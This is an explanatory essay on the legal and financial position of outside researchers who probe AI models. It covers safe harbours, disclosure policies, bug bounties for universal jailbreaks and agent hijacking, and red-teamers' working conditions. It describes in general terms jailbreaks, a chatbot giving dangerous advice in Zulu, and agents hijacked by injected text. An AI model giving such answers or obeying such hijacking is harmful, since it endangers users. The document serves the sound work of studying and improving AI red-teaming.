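Nobody outside the companies knows how often they ban researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026. It doesn't count researchers separately, and they must be a tiny fraction of the total. About one appeal in nine (42,000) succeeded, so a ban doesn't prove that the user did something wrong.

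### Computer-misuse and copyright law

A company could sue over the Zulu test under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised, though it is unclear when an adversarial prompt would count. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

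The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. The newspaper was a litigant rather than a typical researcher, and OpenAI made the allegation in its own defense. Still, a researcher planning a test that OpenAI wouldn't welcome could wonder whether the company would call that hacking too.

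Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover the Zulu test, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice hasn't given anyone unauthorized access to a computer. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, she says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI but had not received it as of January 2026.

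Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to section 1201 that would cover research on generative AI. The office declined in 2024, mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over access, not from copyright law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the office still confirmed the gap in legal protection. Breaking encryption or digital locks for AI research probably remains illegal unless the purpose is security. The office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next set is due in 2027.

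*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the group Disclose.io, finds no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI. The bills regulate developers but could still affect researchers. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". This would give them a reason to block anything that looks like hacking, including a lot of legitimate security work.

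### Reporting and publishing the flaw

If the chatbot does give the instructions in Zulu, the researcher's report to the company will also be a confession to breaking its terms. The company might not answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the chance of a response varied dramatically between companies. When they emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, nobody replied. (OpenAI did widen its safe harbour after reading an early draft of their paper, so it wasn't ignoring them entirely.)

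Companies have better procedures for reports of security bugs than for reports of dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the company to acknowledging a report within three business days, but it excludes adversarial testing of models. Those findings go to a different email address, with no deadline for a reply. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers, the standard public labels for software flaws, excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Without a number, a flaw is harder for others to track, and the researcher has less to show for finding it.

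A flaw in one company's chatbot may also exist in other companies' chatbots. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or don't report it at all. That piece announces *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that proposes a standard flaw report, legal wording to protect researchers, and bounties for a wider range of flaws. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every affected developer.

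The centre would save a researcher from reporting the Zulu flaw to each company separately. It might also offer some anonymity, since the centre would send the report, though a developer could probably find the matching conversation in its logs. The centre would not make developers reply or fix the flaw.

Researchers also take a risk when they publish. For security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody else until it gives written permission. Its separate bounty for model safety flaws requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In 2024, OpenAI required researchers to keep vulnerabilities secret until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers and companies instead agree on a waiting period in advance, usually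 90 days.

If researchers need the company's permission to publish, the company can prevent publication by not replying, and anyone who publishes anyway may lose the safe harbour. Under an agreed 90-day deadline, the researcher can publish on day 91 even if the company has stopped answering.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

A company can sue a researcher or close the account, and Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate safe harbour against each.

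The proposed legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. Under the draft wording, the company would treat such research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

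The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. Under it, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offers a transparent appeal, and restores any account it wrongly closed. The company also runs an access programme with independent review and promises not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers have to report flaws promptly, stay out of other people's data, avoid damaging systems and respect the waiting period. Neither promise protects them from prosecution. For example, testing whether an image generator will produce illegal images can be a crime in some places, and only governments can change those laws.

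Losing an account may be a larger risk than a lawsuit, though a lawsuit is more frightening. In an invented example, a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit costing $300,000 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing an account, along with $20,000 worth of research time. The expected cost is $300 for the lawsuit and $1,000 for the account. Someone whom a $300,000 bill would ruin may reasonably worry about a lawsuit more than its expected cost suggests. But the cases that Longpre and colleagues report from AI safety research involve account closures, which a promise not to sue does not prevent.

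### Who decides what good faith is

Both safe harbours cover only good-faith research, so they offer little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. If the Zulu finding became front-page news, for example, the company could declare that the researcher was only after publicity, and the researcher would lose the protection just when it was needed.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They propose that researchers be judged afterwards, in court if necessary, on whether they followed published rules. HackerOne also opposes leaving the decision to the company in its *Safe Harbor* guidance. Under that guidance, the two sides would try to agree and turn to accepted best practice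 if they couldn't, and the company could not withdraw protection retroactively.

Anthropic says it will generally presume that researchers who follow its rules are acting in good faith. This gives them some protection, because breaking the promise would embarrass the company. But a researcher can't easily enforce the promise, because Anthropic may drop the presumption at its sole discretion.

### What developers promise

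The 2024 paper compared the policies of seven companies. The table gives the parts that matter most to someone who reports a flaw.

| Company, early 2024 | Promise of legal protection | Explained enforcement to users | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
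| Cohere | No formal safe harbour, but allowed adversarial testing if reported | No | No |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* sums up the result: none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

Anthropic now hears appeals, with 398,000 cases in six months. But in May 2026 it still offered only a partial legal safe harbour. It promised not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks and harmful answers were out of scope, so the Zulu test would not have qualified. Anthropic made no promise about accounts in the policy.

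OpenAI's promise was broader, at least in mid-2024, when the company extended its safe harbour to "model issues research". That would probably have covered the Zulu test. By June 2026, OpenAI's general disclosure page had no safe harbour wording of its own and referred researchers to the bug bounty page for the rules. When OpenAI (2026) announced a new bounty for safety flaws in March, it didn't mention a safe harbour either. Even if the promise still applies, it will reassure fewer researchers if they have to search for it.

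HackerOne has tried to make such promises uniform. It released a standard text for AI research on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the text agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, not to sue or report the researcher, and to help if someone else sues. The statement doesn't expressly protect accounts, but a company that has waived those terms has given up its usual reason for closing a researcher's account.

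Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, while its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, and its entry for the AI safe harbour was blank in May 2026, which suggests that the company had not adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked them for comment on the launch.

The 2024 comparison is too old to rely on, so anyone planning to test models from Google, Meta or xAI would need to check their current terms. Rankings may not help much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on whether they disclose their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Read literally, this criterion gives a company the point even if its policy is to sue them all.

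### Attackers who pose as researchers

A serious objection developers have to the technical safe harbour is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to exploit it. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work, and its response there is to give trusted defenders more access.

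The objection that a legal safe harbour would help malicious users is weak. Someone who uses a jailbreak to hurt people has broken the rules and can't claim protection, so the company can still sue. A ban in the terms of service is also unlikely to deter criminals.

This objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress. If an impostor has already obtained useful instructions for a biological weapon, a careful review a month later won't help. Longpre and colleagues offer two main replies.

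Under one proposal, researchers would register their names, institutions, account keys, topics and timetable before testing. When the company's systems flagged a registered account, staff could check whether the conduct matched the plan and contact the researcher's supervisor if doubts remained. They could suspend unregistered accounts as usual.

Registration would make it harder to pose as a researcher, but it favours people at recognised institutions. Southen, a working artist, might not have qualified without a sponsor. Researchers who register also reveal to the company what they are looking for, which is a problem if the company doesn't want anyone to look. An outside body could hold the forms and reveal them only when the company flags an account.

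The second reply is that universities or nonprofits could independently approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. They would have less reason than the company to reject projects that could embarrass it, unless the company picked only friendly reviewers. They couldn't hear everyone's appeal, since Anthropic alone gets about 2,200 a day, but the number might be manageable if only registered researchers could use the process.

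Evaluators can also set rules for themselves in advance. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warn developers before publishing serious flaws when a warning is likely to reduce harm. The policy treats a few severe jailbreaks like security vulnerabilities, puts most bad model behaviour in a separate category, and preserves the group's freedom to publish. A company can check an evaluator's conduct against rules like these, but they don't help it identify who is behind an unfamiliar account.

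None of the replies works well enough for the most dangerous tests, so it seems reasonable for a company to vet people before allowing those. But few tests are that dangerous. Someone posing as a researcher would gain very little from learning that a chatbot copies film stills or gives bad advice in Zulu, so a company could safely protect accounts used for that research now.

### Whether safe harbours bring more reports

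The case for safe harbours depends heavily on researchers' own accounts of what deters them. Longpre et al. based much of their case on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They admit that this leaves out people who were too worried to do the research, and they call for more empirical analysis of the trade-offs.

They report that outside testing was concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models, and that Llama was popular partly because researchers could download it and test it on their own machines without risking an account ban. Llama was also free and gave them deeper access, so the risk of a ban doesn't fully explain their preference. But if it explains even part of it, account closures affect which companies' flaws the public hears about.

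Some evidence on the fear of lawsuits comes from ordinary software security. In a survey that a US government working group published in 2016, 60 percent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The survey did not measure how many actually held back. Safe harbours and bounties have both since become normal in the field, so it is hard to tell whether either one caused the growth in reporting.

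The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Security researchers can often test a program on their own computer, so a promise not to sue removes most of their risk. Someone testing a hosted chatbot also needs the company to keep their account open. And a software bug usually has a specific fix, whereas OpenAI says model safety issues often take substantial research to address. A 90-day deadline could easily pass before the flaw is fixed, leaving the researcher to choose between publishing a working jailbreak and staying quiet for longer.

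HackerOne's AI safe harbour could provide a better test. Companies that adopt it get a public badge, and they can adopt it at different times. If companies with and without the safe harbour also published monthly counts of valid flaw reports, anyone could check whether a company's count rose after adoption and compare it with the counts of companies that hadn't adopted it.

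## Paying for reports of flaws

A safe harbour can stop a company from suing the researcher who tested its chatbot in Zulu, but it doesn't pay for the weeks of testing. A bug bounty might, since it is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that meet set conditions. Software companies have offered bounties since the 1990s, but bounties for unsafe behaviour in AI models are much newer. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbots, though Anthropic was already running a small, invite-only programme.

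### How a bug bounty works

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. It also decides who is eligible. Some programmes take reports from anyone with an account on a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, while others admit only approved applicants. The researcher then searches for flaws, unpaid, and sends in a report with proof, such as the exact prompts and steps that reproduce the result.

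Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, in scope, serious and new. In its rules for AI products, Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about, so the second person to find a flaw could do the same work as the first and earn nothing. If the report passes, the company chooses a payment, usually within a published range, and decides whether the researcher may publish the finding. Because the company writes the rules, judges the report and pays the reward, a researcher who disagrees with its decision has little recourse.

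### Who pays for the failed searches

Let q be the chance that a search ends in a payment, a the size of the bounty and h the hours spent. Then

expected hourly pay = qa / h

Suppose one search in ten finds a valid flaw, but someone else has already reported three in ten of those flaws. Then q = 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. An ordinary search takes 30 hours. A search for a way past a model's strongest safeguards takes 100 hours and is a tenth as likely to succeed. These odds and hours are invented, but the bounties are real amounts that OpenAI has paid or offered.

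| Bounty | Search | Hourly pay if it succeeds | Hourly pay over all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Ordinary | $8.33 | $0.58 |
| $7,500 | Ordinary | $250 | $17.50 |
| $50,000 | Hard | $500 | $3.50 |

For every ordinary search for flaws that a company pays for, researchers carry out about 13 others at their own expense, so paying $7,500 for 30 hours' work is less generous than it may seem.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public contest to break a demonstration version of its safeguards. The company estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That averages about $15 per hour of effort, but nearly all participants received nothing.

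The failed attempts still have some value to the company because they are evidence that its safeguards work. Under the terms of its current bounty, Anthropic may also use all the data that participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything more. Participants get free access to a model for testing, and many presumably enjoy the challenge or want the reputation. Those benefits count toward m, the personal value of disclosing, and probably explain why anyone takes part at these rates.

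A bounty's advertised maximum is a poor guide to what it usually pays. When OpenAI launched its security bounty, Pringle (2023) reported a maximum of $20,000 and an average payout of $1,287.50. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported that by spring 2026 the maximum had risen to $100,000, but the average payout over the previous three months was $590.95.

### What the three companies pay for

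OpenAI runs two bounties for AI safety flaws. The public one, announced in March 2026, mostly covers agents that an attacker can hijack or that do something harmful. The private one covers biology, and OpenAI doubled its top reward in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's bounty is also private and covers biology. Google launched its AI programme in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope.

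The private programmes look for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, not just one.

| Programme | Pays for | Maximum | Entry | Proof | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | Hijacking must work at least half the time | None mentioned at launch |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | By application | Must defeat a set biosafety challenge | Yes |
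| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | By application | Must get detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | Yes |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts or data, theft of models, some phishing and service attacks | $20,000 before bonuses | Public | Reporter must verify the flaw and show a clear threat | None mentioned at launch |

The researcher with the Zulu finding would probably earn nothing from any of them. Anthropic's bounty covers only biological threats. Google excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report harmful answers through a feedback tool in the product. OpenAI's public programme also excludes jailbreaks, though it may pay for other flaws that directly harm users and have a specific fix. A dangerous answer about self-harm could meet the first condition, but training the model better in Zulu is not a very specific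 fix.

Google says a vulnerability bounty is the wrong format for problems with content. This is partly right, because a security bug usually stays fixed, whereas one weakness in a model can produce thousands of slightly different jailbreaks, and a company that paid for each would keep paying for the same flaw. But that is a reason to pay once per weakness, or to pay researchers by the hour, rather than to pay nothing for findings the company wants.

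A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticises all three companies for narrow scopes and low payments. Some of its figures need correcting:

- It gives Anthropic's maximum as $35,000, which matches the company's own page.
- It gives Google's as $20,000. That is the top base reward, and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the higher figure that bonuses can bring it to.
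- It gives OpenAI's biology reward as $25,000, for a programme lasting about three months. Both were true in April 2026, but the reward is now $50,000 and the programme has no end date.
- It reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six reports, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. OpenAI's announcement has no figures to check this against. Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch, so six a few months later is plausible. However, the post dates the programme from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, which makes six look like a worse result than it may be.

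The post also objects that OpenAI requires flaws to be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. OpenAI's announcement applies this rule only to attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, and the programme rules quoted in the post accept less reliable exploits if the impact is high.

Even so, the objection is sound where the rule does apply. If an attacker emails a million people and the hijacking works 5 percent of the time, it still succeeds against 50,000 of them. OpenAI probably adopted the rule because less reliable attacks are more expensive to check. Staff who test an attack that works half the time have a 97 percent chance of seeing it succeed within five attempts. At a 5 percent success rate, they need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But an automated test can run 59 attempts cheaply, so OpenAI could ask for a log of many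 trials and pay according to the expected damage.

### Paid, but not allowed to publish

Participants in Anthropic's private bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak they found, even one Anthropic has since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement.

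Participants also miss out on the public credit that OpenAI gives to people who report ordinary security bugs. For an academic, whose next job depends on publications, the money might not make up for that.

The public loses more, because the bounty turns information that everyone could have used into information that one developer owns. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's programme finds a jailbreak and suspects that it also works on three rival models. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing it outside the programme without consent, so the participant can't warn the rival developers unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic might well agree, but its published terms don't require it to.

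Companies have a strong case for keeping a jailbreak technique secret, at least until they fix the flaw, because publishing a working method for getting biological weapons advice out of a chatbot would be very dangerous. That case doesn't extend to the programme's overall results. A developer could publish how many people searched, for how long, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how quickly it fixed them. Anthropic published most of this after its 2025 contest, and doing so doesn't seem to have helped anyone build a weapon. But if companies publish these reports only when they choose, outsiders can't tell whether a company that stays silent found nothing or found something embarrassing.

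### Red-teamers and data workers

Developers also hire red-teamers, who test a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. A red-teamer on an hourly contract gets paid whether or not the attack works, so the employer bears the cost of failed searches. For difficult work, this makes a contract fairer than a bounty. The employer also chooses what to test and usually owns the results. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which began in 2023, pays outside experts for projects that might take only five to ten hours a year, often under non-disclosure agreements.

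Many of the data workers who label harmful text or rate a model's answers are paid much less. In 2023 *TIME* reported on workers in Kenya who labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for harmful content. Their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. That was 11 to 16 percent of the $12.50 an hour OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, which Sama said also had to cover managers, quality checks and infrastructure.

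*The Guardian* reported in 2025 that pay for contractors in the United States who rated answers from Google's AI started at $16 an hour, or $21 for specialists. That is far more than in Kenya, but not much for work that often requires a degree. Some said they had come across violent and sexual material without warning that it would be part of the job.

Four of the Kenyan workers told *TIME* the job had left them mentally scarred. They could see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time. Both accounts could be true if workers who took a break fell behind on their targets. An employer who wants people to use the support has to pay them for the time and lower the target to match.

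Red-teamers face a further strain because they have to write disturbing messages themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) compares them with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggests borrowing protections from those jobs, such as actors' routines for stepping out of a role. A simpler protection is to let red-teamers choose which topics to avoid. When Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers write almost 39,000 attacks on language models in 2022, they warned the workers about the content and encouraged them to avoid topics they couldn't tolerate. Avoiding a topic is easier for someone with other income than for someone who needs to finish the batch.

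Confidentiality can make the distress worse. Someone who has spent the day persuading a chatbot to describe child abuse may not be allowed to tell a spouse about it. Non-disclosure agreements should at least let workers describe the material in general terms to family, doctors and lawyers. Such descriptions would not reveal anything a competitor could use.

### Whether bigger bounties bring better reports

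The best-known econometric study of bounties is *Hacking for Good* (2021), in which Sridhar and Ng analysed data from HackerOne. Because a company might raise its bounties when it is getting too few reports, they used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the price from such reactions. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in bounties brings only 0.1 to 0.2 percent more valid reports. They also found that programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged, presumably because people had already found the easy bugs. Their model left most of the variation between programmes unexplained.

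If that estimate held for a very large increase, quadrupling every bounty would bring 15 to 32 percent more reports. A company that had been buying 100 reports at $600 each would see its spending rise from $60,000 to roughly $276,000–$317,000, and each extra report would cost it between about $8,000 and $14,400. That is too much for a minor bug but well worth paying to find a flaw that could expose millions of people's conversations.

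Money seems to matter more for serious flaws. In July 2024 Google raised some of its bounties, by up to 200 percent for the most serious bugs. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang et al., 2025) found that Google then received more high-value reports, some from experienced researchers who shifted their attention to those bugs and others from skilled newcomers. With only one company and one increase, it is hard to rule out other causes, but the result fits with common sense, since people will report an easy bug they stumble on for almost any price but will look at the payment before deciding to spend two months on a hard one.

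OpenAI's own numbers are at best weak evidence that larger rewards bring in more reports. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the company had rewarded 209 security reports in the two years before it raised the maximum fivefold in March 2025. Quinn's total a year later was 417, so the yearly rate had doubled. But OpenAI also launched many new products that year, and researchers got much better AI tools. Either could explain the rise.

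In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security bounties again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of its payout ranges for medium, high and critical bugs more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000 before bonuses. The company also pays more for reports that reliably demonstrate the flaw, which makes sense because a clear demonstration saves engineers time. Bonuses are larger at higher levels of a new loyalty scheme. The increase doesn't apply to the public safety bounty, so the gap between what OpenAI pays for reports of security bugs and reports of dangerous agents has grown.

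Payments for universal jailbreaks have risen too. Anthropic's maximum went from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and then to $35,000. Researchers may not be better off, because safeguards have also improved. For example, if the reward doubles but the chance of success falls by three-quarters, expected hourly pay halves.

### The cost of reading reports

Until recently, writing a convincing report took enough work to put off most people who had nothing to report. Language models have removed that barrier. Suppose it costs $1 to have a model write a plausible report, and one in a hundred turns out to be valid and earns $500. The sender makes an average profit of $4 a report, and so has an incentive to send thousands. If each report takes three hours to check, the recipient spends 300 hours to find one real flaw. Nobody compensates the recipient for the 297 hours spent checking the other 99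 reports.

The free data transfer tool curl runs on billions of devices. Its bug bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, more than 15 percent of reports used to be real, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent were. Each report typically occupied three or four members of a small security team for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report, they work at most 20 hours in total for each real flaw at the old rate and at least 60 at the new one. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026.

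An outside fund paid for the bounty, so ending it saved the project time but no money. Curl may also have lost few good reports. If Sridhar and Ng are right that most researchers respond only weakly to price, many of them will still report a serious flaw in curl without payment, while people who send junk in the hope of being paid will go elsewhere. But their estimate doesn't cover abolishing payments altogether, and researchers who need the income may go elsewhere too.

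The problem is AI output that people send without checking, not AI itself. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find possible faults in curl and sent Stenberg a long list, which led to about 50 fixes.

Even Google has struggled with AI-generated reports. In March 2026 it warned of a surge in them, some describing bugs that didn't exist, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. On 1 October it stopped accepting most reports to its bounty for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Google said "the vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The programme paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google still accepts reports about supply-chain attacks and plans to announce a new format in early 2027. Honest researchers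 who were partway through a search in October now have to find another programme that covers the same software, or their work will be wasted.

A refundable deposit would discourage junk reports while turning away fewer good ones than closing the programme would. With a $20 deposit, someone sending automated reports would lose an average of $19.80 in deposits per report and earn $5. A careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time would lose $10 and earn $250. But $20 is a lot of money in some countries, and a company could keep deposits by rejecting reports unfairly, so someone independent would have to hear appeals. Waiving the deposit for people with a record of valid reports would help regulars but not newcomers.

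### Help for volunteer maintainers

The maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, have to read the reports and fix the flaws, but they seldom receive any of the bounty. Genuine reports can overwhelm them, just as junk reports can. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use its strongest models to find flaws, had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. If each took only two hours to check and fix, the total would be 200,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 100 people.

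In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports such projects. In April Anthropic promised another $4 million in donations to open-source organisations as part of Glasswing. Together the donations come to $165 for each of the 100,000 vulnerabilities, enough to pay for perhaps two hours of a skilled engineer's time. The comparison is rough because many of the flaws are in commercial software whose owners can pay for repairs, and the donations also have other purposes. A grant to a foundation also may not reach the volunteer who has to deal with the report.

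In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular security scans if they opt in. The company acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, even though finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. A free scan can help a maintainer who has time to act on it, but it gives one who doesn't more unfixed flaws to feel guilty about. When Google suspended its bounty, it referred researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source code. Paying for repairs now seems a better use of money than paying for reports, because repairs are scarcer.

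Maintainers also need some control over timing. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The reasoning is sound, since it isn't worth keeping a flaw secret for three months if an attacker can find it in a week. But a volunteer with a full-time job may have only four weekends to write and test the repair, while the company that set the deadline has far more engineers available.

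## Grant recipients whose work is open to public scrutiny

A grant pays people for work they might otherwise have to do for free, but it often comes with publicity. From 2017 until it began to close in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Its *May 2021* report (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on independent research into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who looks up his name, including a future employer, can find the amount and purpose of the grant.

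### Why funders publish, and why some now publish less

Publication lets outsiders check for favouritism. AI safety is a small field, and fund managers often know the applicants. A commenter on EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expected many recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people handing it out.

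Publication also lets other funders learn from the results and reassures donors. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, collects money from the public. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to similar causes, several people told EA Funds they were reluctant to support a fund that kept some of its grants private.

Much of the harm from this openness falls on grantees. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that is now called Coefficient Giving, explained in an early post that a funder can't be honest about a disappointing grant without saying publicly that someone else's project disappointed. The grantee is left with a public record of failure, while the funder may earn some credit for candour.

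Open Philanthropy used to write in detail about every grant but had stopped by 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time, and that the general public seldom sent useful criticism. Publishing a grantee's plans could also help opponents anticipate them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder still lists the vast majority of its grants in databases, but in mid-2025 it stopped producing a summary page for most of them.

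Open Philanthropy could publish shorter grant entries because most of its money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so it had less need to win the public's trust. Shorter entries save staff time and can keep a grantee's plans private. But an entry with only a name and an amount still exposes the grantee to scrutiny, and it leaves out the reasoning that might have addressed criticism.

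### What scrutiny costs a grantee

The most predictable burden is lost time. Suppose someone receives $40,000 for 1,000 hours of research and spends 50 of those hours on reports, corrections to the funder's write-up and replies to critics. Then $2,000 of the grant pays for that work instead of research. A university might give much of this work to its grants office and press staff, but a person working alone has to do all of it.

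Some applicants bear part of the burden of transparency without getting a grant. On Manifund, a website where applicants post funding proposals for anyone to read, each listing shows the applicant's name and the amount raised, which is sometimes $0. Donors can compare projects easily, and a good proposal may attract a donor the applicant has never met, but if a bad proposal attracts nobody, anyone can see that.

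Opponents can also use published details against grantees. Open Philanthropy once posted grantees' applications with their permission, including one from *The Guardian* for money to report on factory farming. The meat industry cited the application as evidence that the newspaper was biased. A researcher on a six-month grant doesn't have the editors and lawyers that *The Guardian* has to deal with such accusations.

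In EA Funds (2021), a fund manager gave more personal reasons for wanting privacy. Some applicants worry about future job prospects, and some need money for mental health support. Scrutiny can be unpleasant for the funder's staff too. When a commenter compared EA Funds' request for trust to a con man's, one manager was hurt and found the accusation practically impossible to rebut without sophisticated audits. Grantees accused of wasting money would have even less evidence to offer in their defense.

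Few AI safety grantees have published detailed accounts of having their work scrutinised in public, probably in part because people who dislike publicity don't write public posts about it. The favourable accounts come mostly through organisations that have an interest in sharing them. For example, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, reports that the charities it evaluated generally found the evaluations useful, whether or not ACE recommended them.

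### Records requests

Researchers at public universities can face demands for their emails as well as their results. The climate scientist Michael Mann worked at the University of Virginia until 2005. In 2010 the state's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded documents about five of Mann's research grants, saying he was looking for possible fraud. The university spent nearly $600,000 on lawyers to fight the demand, which Virginia's Supreme Court set aside in 2012.

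Meanwhile, a group that opposed climate regulation had asked for Mann's emails under the state's public records law. The university released about 1,800 and withheld about 12,000. In 2014 the same court upheld its right to withhold them, and said the law's exemption for research was meant to prevent harms such as damage to faculty recruitment and free thought. Several inquiries cleared Mann of misconduct.

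The university won both cases, but they took four years and ran up a bill that few individuals could have paid. Mann had already left for another job, so the university was fighting for its own reasons, and one that cared less about the principle could have handed over everything.

Records requests can also reveal things the public ought to know. In 2015 *The New York Times* used emails obtained from public universities to show how the seed company Monsanto had enlisted academics to defend genetically modified crops. The law can't easily favour good requests over bad ones, because nobody knows what the emails contain until someone reads them.

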